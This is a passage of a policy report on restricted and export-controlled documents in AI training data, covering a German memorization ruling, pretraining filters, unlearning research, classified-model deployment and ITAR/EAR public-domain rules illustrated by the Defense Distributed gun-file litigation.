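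OpenAI also argued that its models reflect patterns learned from all the training data. The court thought it irrelevant whether this is called storage. German law treats a work as copied if it exists in a physical form that people can perceive, directly or with a device. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which leaves out part of the original recording but still counts as a copy. It did not require GEMA to identify which weights held a song. The result would also have been the same if the text had been hard to extract, so on this reasoning a model could contain a copy even if its safeguards always prevented users from seeing it.

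German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts for patterns. The court accepted that this exception can cover copies made while assembling a training corpus, but not copies that remain in the finished model.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post for the legal blog IPKat, argues that a model's ability to reproduce a text does not automatically mean that it stores the text in a legally relevant sense. It also points out that some of the evidence was very short, such as a 25-word chorus. The objection about length has some force for a chorus, but very little for a 304-page novel. The objection about storage is a dispute over what the law should count as a copy, which further experiments would not settle.

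OpenAI appealed the ruling, and the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, listed the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich as of September 2026. The lower court took the same view again on July 31, 2026, when it ruled against the music generator Suno, as Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), that decision directly contradicts a British court's ruling in a case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI.

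For restricted documents, the German court's reasoning matters more than the outcome, because a government that wants to keep a manual secret is rarely concerned about royalties. If higher courts accept that a model's weights can contain a text, developers will find it harder to argue that their models hold only statistics. That would not settle whether export law controls the weights.

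## Filtering documents before training in the Deep Ignorance experiment

A model cannot memorize a document that was never in its training data, so a developer could avoid the problem by leaving restricted documents out. But they are hard to find among hundreds of millions of others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. The experiment removed text about biological threats, not restricted documents, so its results show how well a filter can keep a topic out of a model.

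### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of keywords. To build the list, the team had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. The team then dropped terms that were common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further checks. This stage takes little compute because it only matches words, and it cleared about 92 percent of the pretraining documents.

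A classifier then scores each remaining document on how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the program removes those that score above a threshold. The team trained the classifier on 198,184 labeled documents. Some were scientific papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, because a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same knowledge in another form. The team set the threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the program removed even mildly suspicious documents. With a threshold of 0.5, it removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents.

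Running both stages on all the training data added 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train a model.

The strong filter used no classifier and removed every document that the keyword list flagged, about 35 million out of 410 million pretraining documents (8.42 percent). The weak filter also used only the keyword list during pretraining, but it added the classifier for a shorter final stage of training on higher-quality text.

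### How the filtered models performed

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions. The questions are harmless in themselves, but experts chose them as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Models can often guess the answers from the wording, and always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so the team removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a second version of the test, the model never saw the four options together, and the team checked which one it rated as most probable. Random guessing would score 25 percent on either version.

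| Training data | Multiple choice | Options rated separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When each answer option was rated separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at the format, but the scores do not rule out that some knowledge got past the filter.

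The team observed no loss of general ability. The strong filter lowered the average score on general tests by half a percentage point, and the weak filter raised it by nearly two. However, the models were modest. The team trained them on 550 billion tokens and did not design them to compete with others of their size.

### Further training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and earlier safeguards often failed within a few hundred steps of such training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the biology papers the filter was meant to exclude. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose only safeguards were added after pretraining. The team concedes that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that someone able to run a hundred could easily run more. It expects good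 training text to be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering looks much weaker on another measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then counted how much medical text a model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about 1 billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens. The gap is probably due to the test as well as the smaller model, because a model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of specific facts. The 300 million token figure is therefore not a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

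Glarou and Jaggi raised the requirement to about 2.1 million tokens by adding a reversed training step after every 50 ordinary ones. Each reversed step lowered the probability that the model assigned to some of the removed documents. A developer who used this method on leaked manuals would have to keep the manuals and train on them, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to filter.

Further training is less of a concern for a single filtered manual than for a whole topic. Anyone who can train a model on the manual already has the document they want. Without it, they can only train the model on related text, which might teach it about the aircraft but would not teach it the manual's wording.

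### Search tools

A model can use a document it never trained on if the text is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A safeguard added after pretraining made models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defenses worked when the team both trained a model further and gave it the abstract.

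A chatbot with a search tool can find and read web pages in the same way. Filtering therefore does little to keep it from using a manual that has been on hobbyist sites for years, if the search tool can reach them. The team notes that the model adds little in such cases, because the user could run the same search. Filtering would matter more for a manual that has since disappeared from the web.

### Filtering by topic, by marking or by known document

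The Deep Ignorance filter targets a topic. For restricted documents, a developer could also look for official markings, or for copies of particular documents.

A topic filter is best suited to Restricted Data, because the law defines that category by subject. Filtering military manuals by topic works poorly because their restrictions depend largely on decisions by the office that controls them. A released manual and a restricted one for the same aircraft could be almost indistinguishable to a classifier, so the filter would have to remove most detailed text about the aircraft, including unrestricted brochures and histories, to catch the restricted manual.

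Searching for markings takes little compute and fits the legal categories better, but it could miss restricted pages whose markings are faulty or missing. It would also remove harmless text, such as guides that explain the markings and declassified documents that still have old stamps.

A program can find a known document by comparing each text in the corpus with a reference copy, the way corpus builders find near-duplicates. If it compares passages instead of whole documents, it could catch a single page posted on a forum. This method would rarely remove anything harmless, but it would miss rewordings and any document nobody had listed.

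Removing every copy of a manual prevents a model from memorizing it, but the model could still synthesize the same information from other text on the subject. The Deep Ignorance models did badly on the biology questions after the filter had removed millions of documents on the subject of those questions and related topics. Of the three approaches, only a topic filter would do much to prevent synthesis, and it would also remove more lawful text than the other two.

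### Misses and wrongful removals

A filter that catches more of the documents it should remove usually also removes more that it should keep. When the target documents are very rare, even a low error rate produces far more mistaken removals than correct ones.

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. They assume a corpus of 400 million documents, of which 400 are restricted.

| Filter | Restricted documents caught | Restricted documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
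|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: catches 98%, wrongly removes 8% | 392 | 8 | 32 million |
| Medium: catches 90%, wrongly removes 0.1% | 360 | 40 | 400,000 |
| Narrow: catches 50%, wrongly removes one in a million | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The broad filter removes about 82,000 harmless documents for each restricted one, and the narrow filter removes two.

The broad filter resembles the Deep Ignorance keyword list, which caught 98 percent of the target documents in a test set. Of the documents the list flagged, 44 percent were targets, but targets made up more than a third of the test set. That 44 percent would fall far lower in a corpus where one document in a million is a target. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' error rates on the real training data, because labeling enough of it would have been too much work. The weak filter removed documents such as an article about a college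 basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying.

Losing 32 million harmless documents would probably do little overall damage, since the strong filter removed about that many documents with little effect on general tests. The harm would fall mostly on neighboring subjects. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that an overly aggressive filter for weapons content mainly hurt models' performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. With a filter for military manuals, the affected subjects would probably be aeronautics and mechanical engineering.

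The documents a filter misses matter less if the aim is only to prevent recitation. Suppose 20 versions of a manual survive deduplication and a filter catches 90 percent of them. On average, two would remain, which is fewer than it took for models to start reproducing long passages in the Hubble experiment and similar work. This assumes the misses are spread evenly across manuals, but a filter that misses one poor scan of a manual will probably miss the others too.

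Preventing a model from learning a subject requires more accuracy. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deliberately mislabeled some of the text in an experiment on removing medical knowledge. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. They also suggest that very large models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

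Rathi and Radford's method removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. After this filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Rathi and Radford's method could remove a paragraph quoted in a forum argument and keep the rest. But it would need a classifier that could tell a restricted figure from a public one, which is much harder than recognizing medical language.

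*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that tolerates labeling errors better than filtering does. The method sets aside some of a model's weights for the unwanted subject during training, so that the developer can disable them afterward. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses a similar idea to avoid training a separate model for each group of users. For example, a developer with military customers might want one version with technical material and another without it. But both methods involve training on the unwanted text, so they would not suit a company that has no right to hold it.

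### Building a filter without the documents

O'Brien and colleagues assumed that a developer would have labeled examples of what it wanted to remove, and they had more than 24,000 relevant papers. A developer generally cannot lawfully keep classified texts as examples, even if it found them online, because a leak does not declassify them. Export-controlled manuals may be easier to use, since export law mainly restricts who can receive them. But a US company would have to keep the manuals from foreign employees to avoid a deemed export, and a distribution statement on a manual might bar the company itself from having it.

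Declassified documents are a lawful substitute for restricted ones in training a filter. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), Souza, Coelho and colleagues used nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s and identified 90 percent of the classified ones with less than 11 percent false positives. In a corpus of 400 million documents, an 11 percent error rate would wrongly remove 44 million. The cables also covered subjects such as negotiations and military operations, so a filter trained on them would probably be poor at recognizing a maintenance manual.

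A developer can also generate artificial examples. Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had no labeled documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so they had a model write harmful and harmless ones. Their most accurate classifier scored 0.96 on these documents, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained without a filter. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A filter for restricted manuals could fail in the same way, and a developer without real examples would have trouble noticing.

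*Surprise Masking* (2026) identifies private text by the probability a language model assigns to it. This might help with passwords or personal details, but the figures in a public parts list are probably as hard to predict as those in a restricted one.

The government has the documents and could help developers filter them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that US officials gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, rather than secret texts, for a classifier that screens chatbot conversations about nuclear weapons, and that the classifier missed 5.2 percent of the harmful conversations in tests. To help find known documents, an agency could in principle supply the short numerical codes that deduplication programs use for matching, without sharing the text. But anyone with both the codes and a suspected leak could then check whether the leak was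 genuine, which officials are not supposed to confirm.

The removed documents are also sensitive, and O'Brien and colleagues did not release theirs, as a precaution. A developer who filtered out restricted documents would end up with a collection of them, and would need to delete or secure it.

### What developers say they filter

Developers' documents from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe filtering out personal data, sexual content and material on weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI says in the model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), about the same model, adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets.

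OpenAI's more recent descriptions are broader. Its 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 describes reducing personal information and using classifiers to limit "harmful or sensitive content", such as sexual material involving minors. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, prepared under EU law, lists filtering for quality, duplicates, safety and personal information. The developers of another model, Beam, removed near-duplicates, sexual content and personal data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves more specific detection of individual harms to future work.

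Chen and colleagues tested a filter for training documents in a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, but they do not say whether the company's released models use it. At the setting they chose, the filter lowered a medium-sized model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's lead over guessing.

None of these descriptions mentions export-controlled, classified or distribution-limited documents. A CBRN filter might remove some Restricted Data because of its subject, along with lawful text about nuclear weapons. "Sensitive content" could cover restricted documents, but OpenAI does not define it that way. A fighter jet's flight manual contains no personal data, sexual content or instructions for making a weapon of mass destruction, so it would probably pass all of these filters.

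Developers may filter more than they disclose. Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and copyright risk. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

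## Attempts to remove a text from a trained model

A developer who discovers after training that the corpus contained a restricted manual cannot delete it from the model like a file, because nobody can identify the weights that hold it. The only exact remedy is to train a new model without the manual. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), researchers often call this the "gold standard", because a text that was never in the training data cannot have affected the weights.

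Retraining costs as much as the original training run. The Hubble project, whose largest models have only 8 billion weights, used about 200,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training. That is about 130 days on its cluster of 64 GPUs for all its models together. A commercial developer would pay far more, and would have to pay again if another leaked manual turned up later. It could wait and remove several documents in one retraining, but the old model would probably stay in use in the meantime.

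Some methods give the same guarantee with less retraining, but the developer must build them into the original training run, so they can't help with models already trained without them. Retraining, like filtering, removes only the copies that the developer finds.

### Altering the existing model

Most unlearning methods adjust the weights of the existing model. The simplest is ordinary training in reverse. The developer runs the manual through the model again, but changes the weights to make the actual next tokens less probable. Done alone, this quickly damages the model's other abilities, so many versions add some ordinary training on text that the model should keep:

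*quantity to minimize = error on text to keep − error on text to forget*

A model's error on a text is low when it gives a high probability to the actual next tokens. The error on the manual has no upper limit, since the model can always get worse at predicting it. Too much training to raise that error can leave a model that produces nonsense.

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) is more selective. In a memorized passage, names, dates and technical terms are usually a little less predictable than punctuation and common phrases. SHRED lowers the probability of the memorized token only at the less predictable positions, by default half of all positions, and trains the model to keep its other predictions unchanged.

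Other methods disrupt the model's internal representation of a topic. Each layer of a model computes a set of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. One such method, RMU, pushes the activations in certain layers toward a random direction when the model processes the unwanted text, and is meant to leave them unchanged for other text.

A developer can also use distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. The developer first uses one of the methods above to make the old model unlearn the text, then trains a second model from random weights on the old one's outputs.

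All of these methods need a copy of the text that the model should forget, which a developer may have no right to keep.

### Hubble's unlearning test

Hubble tested unlearning on its largest model trained with the inserted texts. A matching model trained without those texts showed how a model should behave if removal worked perfectly.

The team used the passages from little-read books and the invented biographies that it had inserted into the training data 256 times each. It tried to make the model forget half of these texts and retain the other half. A third group consisted of similar texts that the model had not been trained on. For the book passages, the team measured the probability the model assigned to the text. For the biographies, it tested whether the model could pick out the correct personal detail from the text before it. A perfect method would make the model perform on the half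 to be forgotten as if it had never been trained on those texts, without changing its performance on the other two groups.

The team tried RMU and Representation Rerouting, which both work on activations, and SatImp, which trains against the text itself. It ran each with a range of settings, but none reached the target. SatImp came closest. All three made the model worse on the texts it was supposed to forget, but also on the texts it was supposed to keep and on unseen texts.

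The team first used general Wikipedia text as the material to protect during unlearning, then repeated the test with the actual texts the model was supposed to keep. The overall pattern was the same. This makes the result more discouraging, because a real developer would rarely have a complete list of the neighboring texts to protect. The equivalent task for manuals would be to remove a restricted manual without damaging what the model learned from a released manual for the same aircraft.

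The test covers only texts that the model was trained on 256 times, so it doesn't show whether a manual with 16 copies in the corpus would be easier to remove.

*Hubble* presents these results as graphs. Hu and colleagues, who include three members of the Hubble team, later published numerical results for other methods on the same 8-billion-parameter models. They gave each model the beginning of a biography that was meant to be removed and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the real text, where 1 is a complete match. They also tested each model on MMLU, a general exam.

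| Model | Overlap with forgotten biographies | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.000 | 50.1% |
| Never trained on the biographies | 0.119 | 51.5% |
| Reversed training only | 0.394 | 50.3% |
| Reversed training plus ordinary training | 0.988 | 50.0% |
| RMU | 0.850 | 50.9% |
| SHRED | 0.113 | 51.2% |

SHRED's results came very close to those of the model that had never seen the biographies. Adding ordinary training to protect other text left the memorized biographies almost intact. But MMLU, a general exam, is a much easier test of side effects than Hubble's. A model could keep its MMLU score and still lose the biographies it was supposed to keep, and Hu and colleagues' main results do not include a score for those biographies.

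The results for book passages are less informative. The overlap was 0.197 before unlearning and 0.169 for the model that had never seen the passages, a gap too small to compare the methods properly.

### Removed knowledge often returns

Even when a model passes such tests, the knowledge may still be in its weights. In many experiments, modest further training has restored much of what a model had supposedly unlearned. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can happen even when unlearning appears to have worked perfectly.

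Researchers trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When both were later trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model trained from scratch to imitate the English-only one learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model's weights had evidently kept something from the Korean training that its outputs didn't reveal.

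Distillation into a fresh model also worked when the team used an imperfectly unlearned model as the teacher. But training a fresh model is expensive, so the team developed a cheaper version, called UNDO, that only partly erases the old weights before the imitation begins:

*starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise*

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase, from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. Raising α made the unlearning harder to reverse but increased the training needed to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as hard to reverse through further training as retraining a model on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining required and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

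That is a considerable improvement, but it still takes most of the compute that retraining would. The main experiments also removed whole abilities, such as Korean or multiplication, rather than a single document, and they used small models. On a more realistic test, which removed hazardous knowledge from a Google model with 2 billion weights, UNDO made relearning harder but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 percent on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015 percent as much data as the model was originally trained on.

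Further training also undoes SHRED less than it undoes older methods. Hu and colleagues tested this on facts about fictional authors, measuring how much the average probability of the correct answers rose after modest further training. It rose by 0.67 for RMU, 0.47 for NPO (which trains against the text) and 0.15 for SHRED, compared with 0.05 for a model that had never seen the facts. SHRED therefore left some trace of the facts, though much less than RMU or NPO.

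### Reproducing a text, knowing its content and deleting it

People use "unlearning" to describe several aims that need different methods. A developer may want to stop the model from reproducing a manual's text, to remove the manual's information from the model, or to comply with a legal duty to delete the manual.

Stopping a model from reciting a text is the easiest goal. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer a paraphrase of a memorized passage to the original wording. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the openings of excerpts from books and web pages and counted how often its continuation substantially matched the original. After the training, the rate fell from 15.6 to 1.6 percent for books and from 33.4 to 21.6 percent for web pages. Conventional unlearning aimed at the books cut the book rate almost to zero, but the web rate only to about 28 percent.

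But the model's success rate at reciting famous books and poems on request also fell, from 26.5 to 1.5 percent. The team largely avoided this in another version, which started with a model that could already follow instructions and trained it to copy or paraphrase depending on a setting. With copying allowed, that model recited the classics about as well as before, so the memorized text was still in its weights.

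Training a model to paraphrase a text instead of reproducing it may satisfy a copyright holder, but it may not protect a restricted manual at all, because a reworded maintenance instruction can reveal the same technical information. It might even make the model harder to check, since a search for verbatim matches would find nothing.

Removing the knowledge itself is harder to do and to verify. *ShadowBench* (2026) compares direct questions about a subject with indirect ones that do not name it. After unlearning with NPO, the overlap between Qwen3-8B's answers to direct questions and the correct answers fell from 0.311 to 0.112, but the model still got 64.9 percent of the indirect questions right. Its accuracy on control questions fell from 100 to 75.8 percent, so some of the apparent forgetting was probably general damage. Llama 3 8B seemed to forget more, but only because unlearning had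 badly damaged the whole model.

A model that has lost a fact may invent a replacement. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a model treated with SHRED gave a plausible but false birth date for a fictional author, much as a model that had never seen the author did. This counts as success on the benchmark, but a model made to forget a technical manual could give a convincing but wrong pressure or torque setting.

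Like filtering, retraining does not guarantee that a model lacks the content. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator that was trained only on openly licensed pictures but could still draw Mickey Mouse, probably because the pictures included people's photographs from places such as Disney World.

These methods may satisfy some legal duties but not others. If a law requires removing a document from the training data, a model that still holds the document but never outputs it would probably not comply. Other duties concern only what the public can see. In 2019, for example, the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain results about people from the European versions of its search engine, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues therefore advise judging each method against a specific legal rule, and expect that courts and regulators may have to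 accept reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

Their examples come from copyright, privacy and safety, not secrecy or export control, but the same distinction applies. If a government told a company to stop giving users a manual, blocking the text might be enough. An order to destroy every copy would be much harder to meet, especially if a court agreed with the Munich ruling that memorized text in a model's weights counts as a copy. Regulators in other fields have sometimes sought to have an entire model deleted.

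### Output filters

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check each answer before the user sees it, without changing the weights. A filter could compare the answer with a set of restricted documents and block any long match. The company can add a newly discovered manual to the set without retraining, and the change applies to every user of the service.

But the filter needs something to compare against, so a company may have to keep the information it wants to block, as Bogen and colleagues point out. Like training-data filters, output filters miss paraphrases if they look for exact matches, and block lawful information if they block a whole subject. The book experiments also showed that users can sometimes get around a commercial model's safeguards.

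A filter is a separate program, so it cannot be built into the weights of an open-weight model. A business that builds a product on such a model can add its own filter, but this protects only that product. The original developer must rely on changes it makes to the weights before release, so unlearning that survives further training matters most for these models.

### Keeping models trained on secrets separate

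Another approach is to let a model learn restricted material and control who can use the model. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data (excerpted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*). Models already answered questions in classified settings, but they were not trained on the documents they read.

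The training would take place in data centers accredited for classified work, using a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials planned to test the idea first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

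Such a model would not be available to the public, so the main concern is leaks within the government. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that staff across the Defense Department might use the same model and obtain information above their clearance, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Even people with the right clearance are not entitled to every secret at that level. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq who could ask a model for the real names of informants in Asia.

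Training a separate model for each group would prevent this, but the number of models could grow quickly. If an agency divided its secrets into ten compartments and staff could have access to any combination of them, it might need as many as 1,023 models. With a single model for everyone, the agency would have to rely on filters and the model's refusals to keep the compartments apart.

German describes an alternative, already used by some agencies, that keeps secrets out of the model's weights. The documents are stored in secure libraries, and a search program passes relevant passages to the model when a user asks a question. Each user can search only the libraries they have permission to use, and the system can erase the exchange afterward. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies in May 2026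 to deploy their models on its classified networks.

A model that looks documents up may miss connections it would have learned by training on the whole collection. But if an official decides a user should no longer see a document, staff can remove it from that user's library without changing the model.

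## Gun files posted online and whether publication ends export control

A developer has more reason to worry about a leaked manual in its training data if the manual is still restricted after it is posted online. For export-controlled manuals, this is not always clear, partly because the ITAR and the EAR both exempt public information but define it differently. The longest US dispute over this question concerns 3D-printed gun files that the Texas company Defense Distributed first posted in 2013.

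### The takedown demand and the settlement

In May 2013, Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times within days. The State Department then told the company to take down ten sets of files, including the Liberator's, while officials reviewed them. The department argued that the files might be technical data under the ITAR, and that putting technical data on a website open to foreigners was an export that needed a license. The company complied, but copies had already spread to other sites.

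Cody Wilson, the company's founder, argued that the files were already in the public domain, which the ITAR defines to include information available in libraries and bookstores. He said that people could reach the files on library computers and that a bookstore in Austin was selling them. The department did not accept this, and in 2015 the company sued, claiming that the licensing requirement violated its right to free speech.

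A federal court in Texas refused to suspend the requirement while the case went on, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld that decision in 2016 without deciding the free-speech question. The appeals court reasoned that if the company posted the files and the government later won, the files would stay online forever, whereas waiting would harm the company only temporarily.

The government settled in mid-2018, agreeing to stop controlling the files under the ITAR and to approve them for unlimited public release. Under the ITAR, release with the responsible agency's approval is one way material can enter the public domain. But a group of states sued, and on July 31 a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement. New Jersey's attorney general had also threatened legal action, and the company took its files offline. From August to November it mailed them to customers on USB drives and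 memory cards, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). Export law restricts what goes abroad or to foreign nationals, so it can allow such sales within the country.

### The move to Commerce Department rules

In January 2020 the government moved many ordinary firearms, and the files for making them, from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. BIS, the Commerce bureau that administers the EAR, wrote that its rule "does not deregulate the transferred items". Exporters would still need authorization, including to release related technology to foreign nationals inside the United States.

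In March 2020 a different judge of the Seattle court blocked the transfer of the gun files to Commerce's control. Until that order ended, exporters had to keep treating the files as ITAR technical data, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021). The Ninth Circuit lifted the order in April 2021, in a suit by 20 states and the District of Columbia, as the law-firm publication International Trade Insights reported. The court held that Congress had not allowed courts to review this kind of decision. The files came under Commerce's rules on May 26.

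Neither appeals court decided whether posting a file puts it in the public domain. The files had circulated online for eight years by then, but their legal status changed only because the government rewrote its regulations.

Defense Distributed put the files back on its website in 2020 but no longer lets every visitor download them. According to Krause's opinion, the site screens out people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms license.

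### Free speech and computer code

*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes a 2018 New Jersey law that made it a crime to give files for printing guns to unlicensed people in the state. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment covers computer code only if the use in question involves expressing or communicating ideas, which excludes purely functional code. The company had not described its files well enough for the court to tell whether they were purely functional.

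The ruling concerns a state law, but the same argument arises over export control. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged export rules that kept him from freely posting encryption code. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement between the appeals courts. The Court docketed the petition on August 12 (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). By late September it had told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*) but had not agreed to hear the case.

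A maintenance manual has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than a file that only a printer reads, because the manual is meant to inform people. That claim could still fail. Krause also cites decisions that treat aeronautical charts as technical tools outside the First Amendment, even though they convey information. A court might compare a flight manual's performance tables to those charts.

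### What counts as public

To be in the "public domain" under ITAR, information must be published and generally accessible through one of eight channels. The channels listed in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34 Public domain*, a copy of the regulation checked in February 2026, include bookstores and newsstands, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patents, open conferences and fundamental research at US universities. The most flexible channel allows public release in any form, but only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency", as quoted in NASA's *ITAR Definitions*.

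The rule does not mention websites among its channels, and readers disagree about whether open websites qualify. Export Law Blog reported in 2015 that the State Department had refused to treat pictures on the internet as public domain, but the University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* lists websites that anyone can open among the qualifying sources. The department's reading fits the text better, because the approval requirement would be nearly pointless if any open website qualified.

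An unapproved document might still qualify through a different channel. Gaijin's founder said that legitimate-looking websites sell restricted manuals, and the bookstore channel does not expressly require the seller to have approval. It is unclear whether such a website is a bookstore or whether an unlawful sale counts, and a cautious company would not assume either.

The EAR exclusion is broader. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The rule's non-exhaustive list of examples includes posting on a website open to the public. The rule does not require an agency's approval.

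Some gun files stay under the EAR even after someone posts them on the internet for anyone to download. This exception covers files for producing certain firearms or their frames or receivers, if the files are ready to go into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. Defense Distributed's collection also includes plain text files about assembly methods, which would probably count as published once they were online because they cannot go straight into such a machine. But a text corpus could also contain files that fall under the exception. G-code, one of the formats the rule names, consists of machine commands written as ordinary text, so a crawler that collects code could pick it up.

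### Documents released without authority

Most of the ITAR's channels leave open what happens when someone releases technical data through them without the right to do so. The State Department tried to settle this in a proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015). The proposal would have replaced the closed list of channels with a general definition much like the EAR's, and it named open websites as an example. But information released without authorization would have stayed under control. That authorization could have come from the State Department, the Defense Department's security review office, a contracting authority or another official with the power to give it.

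The proposal also covered people who passed on material someone else had leaked, but they would have broken the rules only if they knew the original release was unauthorized. A hobbyist who found a manual online and shared it in good faith would have been safe until the government told them about the leak.

The department said the authorization requirement only stated existing law more clearly. That is debatable, because the current list requires approval for public release "in any form" but not for distribution through bookstores or libraries.

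The proposal never became law. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Revisions to Definition of Export and Related Definitions* (2016) adopted new definitions of "export" and "release" but left the rest to separate rulemakings. A later interim rule from the department addressed some of the remaining proposals and postponed the others again, and the old list of channels was still in force in 2026. The protection for people acting in good faith also never took effect, so someone who shares a leaked ITAR manual today cannot point to a provision that excuses them because they did not know its status.

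The EAR definition does not specify who must have released the information. On one reading, a leaked document on an open website is published because anyone can get it. On another, a page marked with a distribution statement carries restrictions on further dissemination, so it is not published and stays under control. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* advises that people may publish EAR information unless something such as a non-disclosure agreement or distribution restriction prevents them. This suggests that leaking a marked manual is improper, but it leaves open whether the next reader is still bound. The second reading is more convincing for a manual with its cover attached than for a single unmarked page, because a reader of that page would see no restriction.

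### Crawling a leaked manual

No court or agency appears to have applied these rules to a training corpus. One can therefore only infer how they would apply if, for example, a US developer's crawler copied a leaked military aircraft maintenance manual that had never entered the public domain as the ITAR defines it.

Downloading the manual to a computer in the United States is not in itself an export, because nothing has left the country and no foreign national has received it. In 2016 the Department of State explained that someone who opens technical data from abroad does cause an export, "even if only as a transient or temporary document in electronic storage". By that reasoning, a developer also exports the manual if it copies its corpus to a data center in Ireland.

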